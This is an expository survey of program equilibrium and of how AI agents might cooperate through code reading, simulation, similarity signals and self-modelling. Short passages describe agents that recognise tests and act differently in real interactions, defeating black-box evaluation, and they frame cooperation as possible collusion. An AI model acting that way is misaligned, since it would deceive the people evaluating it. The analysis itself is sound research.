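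Critch and colleagues had considered this symmetry but couldn't use it, because the swap didn't extend to the proof checker. It does in Duclaux and colleagues' system, where the axioms number the moves 0 and 1 without settling which is which. Swapping the moves therefore turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which can't happen in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by default, whatever the value of k. The result may not hold for proof systems that treat the two moves differently.

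With a large k and the payoffs from the swap, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four programs, and better against two of them, so a player choosing from this list would have no reason to submit CupodBot.

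Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Lean checks proofs the same way regardless of who wrote them, so the AI's involvement doesn't make them less reliable. Readers still have to judge whether the ten definitions the proofs rest on describe the intended game.

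Such checking is valuable here because experts' intuitions are often wrong, as Critch and colleagues' audiences found. Critch and colleagues were themselves wrong about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects." They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that, given a large enough k, it defects against every partner. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program defects would make "I cooperate" false, so it would also prove the "if" statement, and the program would defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The program does badly here because it can prove something true about itself, that it will defect, and this makes its reasoning about what would happen if it cooperated worthless.

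### PrudentBot: taking advantage of CooperateBot

FairBot gets a payoff of 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and their PrudentBot corrects it with a second test.

```
PrudentBot(partner):
    if there is a proof that partner(PrudentBot) = cooperate
    and a proof that partner(DefectBot) = defect:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
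```

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it can't be exploited, for the same reason FairBot can't.

The second proof needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates finds nothing. Proving that the search finds nothing requires establishing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds consistency as an assumption in its second test.

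FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that repaying such blind trust isn't a virtue. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the person should repay it by going out. Barasz and colleagues accept that the case would be different if the virus could predict the person's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if the person cared about viruses as much as about friends. So they object to cooperating with partners whose moves don't depend on one's own, not to repaying trust in general.

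No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every possible partner, because someone could write a partner that recognises that program's text and defects only against it.

It's also unclear whether PrudentBot still works when its search is limited to proofs of a certain length. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to hold for such versions with the right settings. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot that allows k characters for each of its two proofs. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on its second test, which requires proving within about k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. It is an unsolved problem in logic whether such a short proof exists. If none exists, the two copies defect against each other.

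DupocBot doesn't have this problem, and it also does well in a larger group of programs. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria among eight programs, including the four in the table. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players submit DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. They then ran a replicator simulation like the one Tewolde and colleagues used for language models. All the populations they tried ended up cooperating fully, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the same kind of unsolved problem, and when they assumed the opposite answer, about 96% of populations ended up cooperating. When programs had only partial information about each other, full cooperation required a minimum level of transparency.

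### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs are of little use if the partner is a neural network with billions of weights, because there may be no manageable proof about what it does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having language models write strategies as readable code. A program can also run its partner without trying to understand it. Two programs that do this could simulate each other forever, but *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to prevent that.

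```
SimulationBot(partner):
    with probability e:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run partner(SimulationBot) and make the same move
```

When two of these programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But at every level, the program has a probability e of cooperating without simulating anything. With e = 0.1, each program starts a chain of nine nested simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this move, and each program further up does the same, until both cooperate in the real game. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, except that the "last move" it copies comes from a simulation, and the real game is played only once.

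Suppose a partner cooperates with probability q when it faces this program. The program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. In the swap, the partner receives 3 whenever the program cooperates and gives up 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so on average it earns

3[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 3e + q(2 − 3e).

If e is below 2/3, the partner earns more by cooperating more often, so its best reply is to cooperate every time and earn 2. With e = 0.1, a partner that always defects earns only 0.3. At e = 2/3, the partner earns 2 whatever it does, and above 2/3 it earns more by defecting.

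Unlike the proof-based programs, this one can be exploited slightly. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability e, so it loses e on average, or 0.1 in the example. A smaller e reduces the loss but makes the chains longer. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. It relies on the partner behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program game guarantees this because the partner receives the same input in both cases, but an AI agent that can recognise a test might behave differently.

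Oesterheld's later paper shows that programs of different designs can cooperate with each other. The simulation program copies FairBot's move, so if FairBot can prove that the simulation program cooperates, both cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies, as before, that they do. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the simulation program. The original version requires proof that its partner defects against DefectBot, but the simulation program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. The modified version accepts proof that its partner defects against DefectBot with high probability. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the others.

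### The limits of simulation

With three players, the simple design may never finish running. A program that simulates both of its partners with probability 1 − e starts 2(1 − e) new simulations on average. If e is 0.1, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so the number tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues' formula then gives at most a 1 in 9 chance that the process ever ends.

In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program first draws a random round number and acts as if it were at that round of a repeated game. It then simulates the other programs only at earlier rounds, so the process has to end. If all the programs take their random numbers from a shared source, they agree on which round it is. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain essentially all the payoffs in the folk theorem, as well as payoffs that require a shared lottery. The programs need to store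 and reuse simulation results, because otherwise the expected running time can be infinite.

Without a shared source of randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that comparing texts can. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who tries to run off with more gets 14, and the pirates who cooperated get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one pirate alone can't pay the lawyer once the gold is gone. Two pirates can therefore punish a thief only if they both hire the lawyer on the same occasion.

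Programs with separate random numbers draw different round numbers, so one may detect a theft in its simulations when another doesn't. Under the design with random rounds, a first pirate who steals three-quarters of the time averages more than 10.6 pieces, however the other two respond. Cooper and colleagues prove that no purely simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, as long as the programs don't punish others by refusing to finish. Programs that compare texts can sustain it, because a payoff of 10 pieces each satisfies Tennenholtz's conditions.

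Even with two players, a single simulation may not be enough. In another of their games, a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it. Money sent doubles to $6, and the receiver can be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything. Suppose the sender's program simulates the receiver once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. A receiver that is greedy with probability q gets the money with probability 1 − q and then keeps 2 + 4q on average, so it earns (1 − q)(2 + 4q). Being greedy a quarter of the time earns it $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. Cooper and colleagues have the sender simulate the receiver twice, independently, and send the money only if it is fair both times. The receiver then earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. The sender can safely run two simulations because the receiver's program, which returns $4, doesn't simulate anyone.

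### What each program has to know about itself

CliqueBot needs an exact copy of its own text, because a single wrong character would make it defect against an identical program. But the copy serves only as a password, so any other long string that only the right partners had would work too.

FairBot and DupocBot don't have to examine their own code before they start or know their own move. But they need a correct reference to themselves, because each checks how its partner treats that exact program. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which is like FairBot except that it cooperates if it can prove that its partner cooperates with FairBot, rather than with JustBot itself. Suppose JustBot meets a partner that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text. JustBot proves that this partner cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates, and the partner defects and gets 3.

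Two JustBots still cooperate with each other. Each can prove that the other cooperates with FairBot, because FairBot provably cooperates with itself. Neither JustBot refers to itself, so programs can cooperate without a self-model. But two JustBots are not a program equilibrium, because either player could switch to the program that exploits JustBot. FairBot is protected from this exploitation because it refers to itself correctly.

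The simulation program needs only a copy of itself that its partner can run. It can pass on this copy without reading it, and it can find out its own future move only by running the partner. But the copy has to be the right one. If the program passed on an old version of itself, it would make whatever move the partner made against that version, and a partner that could tell the versions apart could exploit the program as easily as it could exploit JustBot.

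None of these programs has to predict its own move before deciding. When two FairBots meet, each does find a proof that implies its own cooperation, but it decides at the same moment it finds the proof. All the designs require the partner to have accurate information about them. If a player could show CliqueBot's text while running DefectBot, every CliqueBot would cooperate with it and get −1. The same player could fool FairBot and the simulation program by showing them CooperateBot's text, since they would be analysing or running a program that wasn't playing.

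## How much must agents know about each other?

The programs in the previous section could read each other's complete code, but AI agents that meet in a market will rarely be able to. A company may let outsiders query its model while keeping the weights secret, and users have good reason to hide their agents' instructions, which may include the lowest price they would accept. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, two agents may know little more about each other than that they belong to the same model family or come from the same company.

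*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems that would remain even if companies published everything. When two neural networks read each other, at least one must take in a network no smaller than itself, but machine learning has mostly succeeded with networks far larger than their inputs. Full transparency also creates many equilibria, and in some games a few of these leave the players worse off than the equilibria of the original game.

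### A single number about similarity

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore study a game with much less information. Each player submits a policy, a rule for choosing a move. Before moving, each policy receives one number that measures how differently the two policies make this particular decision. A mediator might supply the number after examining both policies, or the agents might be able to see that the same code base produced them.

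Each of the simplest policies has a threshold, and it cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. Otherwise it defects. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each policy and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the first policy has a threshold of 1/2 and the second a threshold of 3/4, so the gap is 1/4. The first policy cooperates if 1/4 plus the noise is at most 1/2, which happens with probability 1/4. The second cooperates if 1/4 plus the noise is at most 3/4, which happens with probability 1/2. With the payoffs from the swap, the first player gets 3 × 1/2 − 1/4 = 1.25 on average, and the second gets 3 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0.25.

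Each player would do better by matching the other's threshold. If the first player raised its threshold to 3/4, the gap would disappear, both policies would cooperate with probability 3/4, and the first player would get 1.5. If the second player lowered its threshold to 1/2 instead, both policies would cooperate with probability 1/2, and the second player would get 1.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate and each player gets 2. The table shows what happens if one player moves its threshold by 0.2 while its partner stays at 1.

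| Own threshold | Own chance of cooperating | Partner's chance of cooperating | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Lowering the threshold by d, for any d up to 1/2, widens the gap by d and makes the player's own policy stricter by d, so that policy cooperates with probability 1 − 2d. Only the wider gap affects the partner's policy, which cooperates with probability 1 − d. The player gains 2d by sending its object less often but loses 3d because its partner also sends less often, so it gets 2 − d. Lowering the threshold by more than 1/2 can't help, because the player's own policy already never cooperates at d = 1/2. Raising the threshold by d gives the player 2 − 3d, since it still always cooperates but its partner cooperates less often. Neither player gains by changing its threshold alone, so a threshold of 1 for both is an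 equilibrium.

This depends on the payoffs. The player's own cooperation falls twice as fast as its partner's, so the object it receives has to be worth at least twice as much to its user as the one it gives up. In the swap, it is worth three times as much. If each object were worth only 1.5 to the other user, both players would want to lower their thresholds.

Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, including 1/2, where each player gets a payoff of only 1. A player who raises its threshold alone doesn't cooperate more often, and the wider gap makes its partner cooperate less. Two policies that always defect are in equilibrium too.

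Without noise, a player could exploit a partner whose threshold is 1 by choosing a threshold of 0.4. Both policies would receive the number 0.6, so the partner's would cooperate, the player's would defect, and the player would get 3. With noise, the partner's policy would cooperate only 40% of the time, and the player would get 1.2. Without noise, the only safe way to cooperate would be a threshold of 0, which works much like CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a partner whose threshold is exactly the same.

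The amount of noise doesn't matter, because doubling it just doubles the thresholds that players need. But the result depends on whether the noise has an upper limit. If the noise follows a bell curve, it has no limit, so only a policy that cooperates with everyone is sure to cooperate. A partner could exploit that policy, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. When the benefit is exactly twice the cost, for example, each player cooperates at most half the time.

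The number also has to be hard to fake. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to make their partner's policy receive a 0, whatever the real difference is. Suppose such a player always defects against a partner with a threshold of 1 and succeeds in faking the number with probability m. It earns 3m on average, so if m is above 2/3, it earns more than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

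A policy in this game only compares one number with its threshold. It doesn't predict its own move or its partner's, and it needs no information about why the number is low. Only the source of the number needs accurate information about how the two policies decide. The players who choose the thresholds are in an ordinary strategic situation, so Oesterheld and colleagues can leave aside the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory over whether to cooperate with a copy.

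One number can support all the cooperation that full transparency can, if it comes from the right measure of difference. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with a measure that is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 if either submits anything else. Each policy plays its part of the deal when it receives a 0 and punishes its partner when it receives a 1. This works more like a password than a measure of similarity, and it can support very unequal deals.

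More natural measures lead to fairer results. In games like the swap, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The proof assumes that the measure treats the players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does, and that a player can make itself look different whatever move it plans to make. Under these conditions, a player who got less than its partner could do better by submitting a copy of the partner's policy.

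Getting agents to learn this kind of cooperation is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a network could cooperate to any degree. The two networks took turns learning the best reply to each other. When they started from random settings, they ended up at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. A network has no reason to cooperate with similar partners until its partner does the same, so neither starts.

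The networks did better when they first practised against copies of themselves and against random networks. With this practice, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The networks had cooperated almost fully after practising, but they lost much of that cooperation once they began training against each other. They were also built for this game, unlike the language models that other researchers have since given similarity scores.

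### A belief about the partner

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its partner, rather than giving each pair of agents a similarity score. The belief assigns a probability to every program the partner might be. They adapted the eight programs from their earlier analysis, including DupocBot and CupodBot, to work with beliefs. An adapted program applies its old rule to each candidate and adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, which they call its caution.

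Suppose DupocBot thinks there is a 60% chance that it faces another DupocBot, a 15% chance that it faces CooperateBot and a 25% chance that it faces DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, and their probabilities add up to 75%. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.7 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

Like the original, the adapted DupocBot needs a correct reference to itself, but it can now be exploited. If it cooperates because of the 75% and its partner is DefectBot, it gets −1.

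The transparency level is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its partner that a signal removes on average. If all eight programs are equally likely at first, identifying one takes three yes-or-no questions, or 3 bits of information. If the signal leaves an average of H bits of uncertainty, the transparency level is 1 − H/3. It is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the partner. At a level of 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, which is like guessing among three equally likely programs.

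Duclaux and colleagues compared two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals concentrate a program's belief on candidates that act like its real partner, measured by how many of the eight programs the candidate and the partner treat differently. Syntactic signals concentrate it on candidates whose code has a similar structure to the partner's, measured by how many edits would turn one into the other. For each kind, the researchers raised the transparency level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at each of nine levels of caution. At every step they computed all the equilibria and ran the replicator simulation from random starting populations.

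The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it. This fits how the programs work. A slightly clearer belief has no effect until the total reaches the caution level, and then the program switches from defecting to cooperating.

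Below the thresholds, the simulated populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every transparency level.

More cautious programs need more information before they can cooperate. At a caution of 1, they need to identify their partner exactly, because any weaker signal leaves some probability on every program, including DefectBot. When programs are less cautious, signals of similar code allow cooperation at lower transparency levels than signals of similar behaviour, but the reverse is true when caution is 0.8 or 0.9.

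The exact numbers probably wouldn't carry over to real agents. In this experiment, a program's belief about its partner can be vague, but the real partner is always the likeliest candidate, whereas a real agent might have evidence that misleads it. The equilibria also depend on which programs the players can choose from, and the thresholds in the table come from the original eight. At full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues added two more programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. Full cooperation was still an equilibrium, but 2.5% of the simulated populations no longer reached it.

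The thresholds also depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths from the previous section. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that no short enough proof exists. If one does, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperation also becomes possible at some low levels of transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns. More information would then sometimes make cooperation harder. This matters for anyone who hopes to control cooperation, or the collusion it represents in Duclaux and colleagues' model, by adjusting what agents can learn about each other.

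### Changes that the partner can't see

An agent could know a great deal about its partner and still have no idea what the partner will do in this game, so the kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise by defining undetectable deviations. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit and every belief that program might receive, it can replace the program with another that looks the same to its partner but makes whatever move the player wants.

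They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and nobody randomizes, the program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium. The first player could switch to a lookalike program that makes the best reply to the second program's move. The second program would receive the same belief as before, so it would make the same move. Because the first player can't gain by switching in equilibrium, its original move must be a best reply. The same is true for the second player, so the two moves are a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, the players can reach any Nash equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that always make its moves, and these programs are themselves in equilibrium.

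In the swap, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, even if only one player can deviate without being detected. That player's move must be a best reply, so it defects. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating, but can guarantee at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too. Being perfectly readable therefore doesn't help an agent that can't read its partner.

The theorem describes one way for cooperation to fail, but cooperation can also fail when every deviation is visible. In the experiment with eight programs, each program produces a different belief in its partner except at a transparency level of 0, so a partner could in principle notice any switch to another program. The programs still mostly fail to cooperate below the thresholds because their rules respond only to the total probability, not to finer differences.

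Duclaux and colleagues apply the theorem to black-box testing, in which an agent learns about its partner only by observing what the partner does on test inputs. Suppose a buyer's agent puts a seller's agent through 1,000 practice swaps, and the seller's agent sends its object every time. If the seller's agent can tell the real swap from the practice ones, for example because the real one uses a live payment account, the seller could submit a program that sends the object in every practice swap and keeps it in the real one. Its test results would be identical to those of a program that always sends the object. More practice swaps wouldn't help, because the program would send the object in those too.

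Testing can support cooperation only if the agent can't tell the real interaction from a test. The simulation program in the previous section depends on the same condition, and Duclaux and colleagues note that AI systems that recognise evaluations raise this concern. The problem also limits what a similarity score can do. Oesterheld and colleagues' score compares how the policies make the present decision, but a score based only on past answers could miss deviations from them.

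### Believing that one can be seen

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) starts from what a player believes about being observed, whereas the models so far specify what the partner really observes. Players are translucent if they think that a change in their plans might show and that others might change their plans in response. In the paper's example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board and believes a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, in which case the other firm would sue too. If each firm otherwise expects peace, suing gains it r but costs it εp on average, so it holds back whenever εp is greater than r. Neither firm has to know the other's decision procedure, whereas in a program equilibrium everyone's programs are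 known. Halpern and Pass also show that if players must believe that others would stay rational after a deviation, fewer outcomes are possible than in program equilibrium, because this rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use the idea to explain why people cooperate in anonymous, one-time experiments. Suppose a player expects its partner to cooperate with probability β, and believes that, with probability α, the partner would detect a plan to defect and defect too. In the swap, cooperating is worth 3β − 1 and defecting is worth 3β(1 − α), so cooperating is better if 3αβ is greater than 1. If the player is sure that its partner means to cooperate, it must believe the chance of detection is more than 1 in 3 for cooperating to be better. If β is 0.8, that chance must be more than about 42%.

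People who play anonymously over computers can't see each other's plans, so this belief would be false, but it would still lead them to cooperate. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry it over from everyday life, where faces and habits reveal plans. They cite an experiment in which 37% of people cooperated when they didn't know their partner's move, but only 10% did when they knew it. Translucency would explain the drop, because a partner who has already moved can't react. The evidence is indirect, since nobody had measured how visible players in these games believe they are. Capraro and Halpern also acknowledge that a rival model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, fits the main patterns equally well.

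## Does cooperation become rational for agents that predict themselves?

To predict its partner, an agent may have to predict what the partner expects of it. That expectation may depend on what the partner thinks the agent expects, and so on without end. FairBot avoids a similar regress with the help of Löb's theorem, but it has to read its partner's code. Agents that can't read each other's code have to learn from each other's behavior.

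Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such learning works under a certain condition. Their agents play the same game repeatedly. Each agent assigns a probability to every strategy it thinks its partner might be using, updates these probabilities after each round, and plays the best reply to its current beliefs. If each agent starts by giving its partner's actual strategy any probability above zero, a condition known as a grain of truth, the agents' forecasts become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

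The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because correcting one agent's list can create a gap in the other's. Suppose the first agent's best reply isn't on the second agent's list. The second agent could add it, but the longer list changes its beliefs and perhaps its own best reply, which may not be on the first agent's list. The two lists therefore have to contain, from the start, whatever best replies the agents will work out from them.

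Even when two such agents succeed in learning about each other, they both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they care only about the current swap.

### An agent inside its own model

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, has the agent include itself in its hypotheses, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's agents have hypotheses about everything except themselves. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including how likely the agent is to take each action. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it is also unsure how it makes its own decisions. The team calls it an embedded Bayesian agent.

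For each possible action, the agent works out which universes would still be likely if it took that action, and uses them to forecast what would follow. It takes the action with the best predicted outcome, then updates its beliefs on both what it did and what it saw.

Suppose an agent facing the swap thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner is an exact copy, which will do whatever it does. Otherwise the partner is a stranger that is equally likely to send or keep its object, whatever the agent does. The agent also thinks that it is equally likely to send or keep its own. Its beliefs are then:

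| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Agent defects | 10% | 40% |

If the agent considers cooperating, only the top row is left, and the partner's chance of cooperating is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If it considers defecting, that chance is 20%. Cooperating is worth 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent cooperates. If it had kept its beliefs about its partner separate from those about itself, it would have used 50% in both cases. Cooperating would then be worth 0.5 and defecting 1.5, so it would defect.

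The Google team calls beliefs like those in the table "coupled." Neither agent influences the other in any of the universes. The agent's beliefs link the two agents' actions only because it is unsure which universe it is in, and its own action is a clue. The team proves that without coupling, an agent that predicts itself and plans optimally behaves exactly like one that leaves itself out of its model.

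How well the agent forecasts its own action matters little. If it thought it was 90% likely to cooperate, and a copy would still match it, the same calculation would give 80% and 20%. An optimal planner ignores its self-forecast when it chooses, but planners that work out only a few steps ahead use theirs to predict what they will do after that. If the grain of truth assumption holds, the self-forecast becomes accurate with experience anyway.

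But the agent must never be completely certain of its own action. An agent that gave itself no chance of defecting would have an empty bottom row, and no way to work out what it could infer from defecting. The team requires a "grain of uncertainty," meaning that the agent gives every possible course of events a nonzero probability. For the limiting case in which an agent is certain, the team fills in the missing forecasts from a series of models, each slightly less uncertain than the last.

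### How similar the partner has to be

If the partner is certain to match the agent's action, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Now suppose that the partner matches with probability p, whichever action the agent takes. If the agent cooperates, the partner cooperates with probability p, so the agent gets 3p − 1 on average. If the agent defects, the partner cooperates with probability 1 − p, so the agent gets 3(1 − p). Cooperating is better when

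3p − 1 > 3 − 3p, or p > 2/3.

| Chance of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

A near-copy can therefore be good enough, but the threshold depends on the payoffs. If each object were worth only 1.5 to the other user, p would have to exceed 5/6.

Two agents can make the same move more than two-thirds of the time and still each do better by defecting. Suppose two unrelated agents each cooperate 90% of the time, independently. They make the same move in 82% of swaps, but the partner's chance of cooperating is 90% whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting 2.7. Cooperating is the better choice only if the partner's chance of cooperating is more than 33⅓ percentage points higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects. In the earlier example,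 the difference was 80% minus 20%, which equals the 60% chance that the partner was a copy. If the partner is either a copy or a stranger whose move is unrelated to the agent's, the agent should cooperate when it thinks the chance of a copy is more than one in three.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests that an agent could get the figures it needs by observing similar agents facing the same decision and recording what they did and how well they fared. The records have to separate cooperators from defectors, since a single rate of agreement could hide the problem with the two unrelated agents.

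### Learning that the partner is a copy

The Google team also shows how agents could discover their similarity by playing against each other. In its example, two identical agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, but neither knows that the other is a copy. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect its choices.

With the payoffs from the swap, suppose each agent starts with a 10% belief that its partner is a copy, and expects a stranger to be equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of the first few rounds. Cooperating requires a belief above one-third, so both defect in the first round. A copy's move would certainly match the agent's own, while a stranger's would match half the time, so the belief rises to 18%. It reaches 31% after the second round and 47% after the third. Both agents cooperate in the fourth round, and they continue to cooperate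 because each match strengthens the belief.

Suppose instead that each agent thinks half of all strangers always defect against a partner that defects. Such a stranger would match a defecting agent every time, just as a copy would. Each agent therefore never becomes more than about 18% confident that its partner is a copy, and both defect forever.

By the end, these agents correctly predict their own moves and each other's, so their self-models are accurate in that sense. The two agents are also identical, yet they never cooperate. They lack a justified belief that they are alike, and the only behaviour they ever see doesn't give them enough evidence for one.

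The team's remedy is a better starting point. They argue that a rational agent should favour simple hypotheses, and that a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents, because one description covers both agents. They prove that a standard way of favouring simplicity, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description, always produces coupled beliefs. This makes the belief in copies less arbitrary. But there are far more ways for two agents to differ than to be identical, and the proof doesn't show that the coupling is strong enough for cooperation in any particular game.

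### Stable behaviour and false beliefs

A Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player changed its strategy, the others would keep theirs. The Google team replaces the Nash equilibrium with two new kinds of equilibrium for agents whose strategies may be related.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays the strategy that is best according to its own beliefs, and it treats its own action as evidence about the other agents. These beliefs must give the right probabilities for everything that happens during play, but they can be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

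An embedded equilibrium is more demanding because the agents must know each other's strategies and share one account of how those strategies are related, perhaps because a developer has told them that they are copies. Each agent uses this account to judge the actions it doesn't take. Mutual cooperation in a single swap is an embedded equilibrium if the shared account is that the agents' moves always match. But every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if the shared account is that the strategies are independent, so mutual defection remains possible.

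The team proves that embedded agents in a repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The agents must see each other's moves, know their own payoffs, and have both the grain of truth and the grain of uncertainty. If they also all hold the same beliefs, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective ones involve behaviour that no embedded equilibrium can produce.

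This gap matters because agents can be stable while holding false beliefs about how similar they are. Suppose two unrelated agents each believe that the other would match any move they made. Both cooperate and get 2, and nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. But if either had kept its object, the other would still have sent its own, and the defector would have got 3. The mistake benefits both agents, much as a false belief in being observed helps the translucent players in Capraro and Halpern's model.

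Agents can share the same false beliefs. The proof about identical beliefs uses whatever the agents believe as their shared account. The two copies that defected forever meet this theorem's conditions, although both greatly underestimated how alike they were.

An agent can reach the same behaviour without including itself in its model. The Google team describes an agent that thinks its partner might be part of a machine that copies the agent's moves, so that cooperating would cause the partner to cooperate. This belief is false, but it leads to cooperation under the same condition as the belief that the partner is a copy of the agent. The two agents differ only in their reasons, though the team argues that the belief in a copy is better supported because it is simpler.

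False beliefs can do more damage when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring. The team proves that any combination of fixed strategies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent could go on sending its object to a partner that never sends anything back, because it believes that any change would leave it with the worst possible result forever. Since it never tries anything else, it never learns that this belief is false. Coupled beliefs could make this trap worse, since the agent may treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Experimenting at random would expose the error, but it can also do the agent lasting harm.

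### Reflective oracles

These results depend on the grain of truth, so the team has to show that embedded agents can have one. It wants the agents' hypotheses to include every universe that a computer could simulate. But no computer program can work out the ideal action while weighing that many universes, so an ideal agent's hypotheses would leave out any universe that contains such an agent, including its own.

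To fill this gap, the team uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether any program, including itself, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number. The program it queries about may also use the same oracle.

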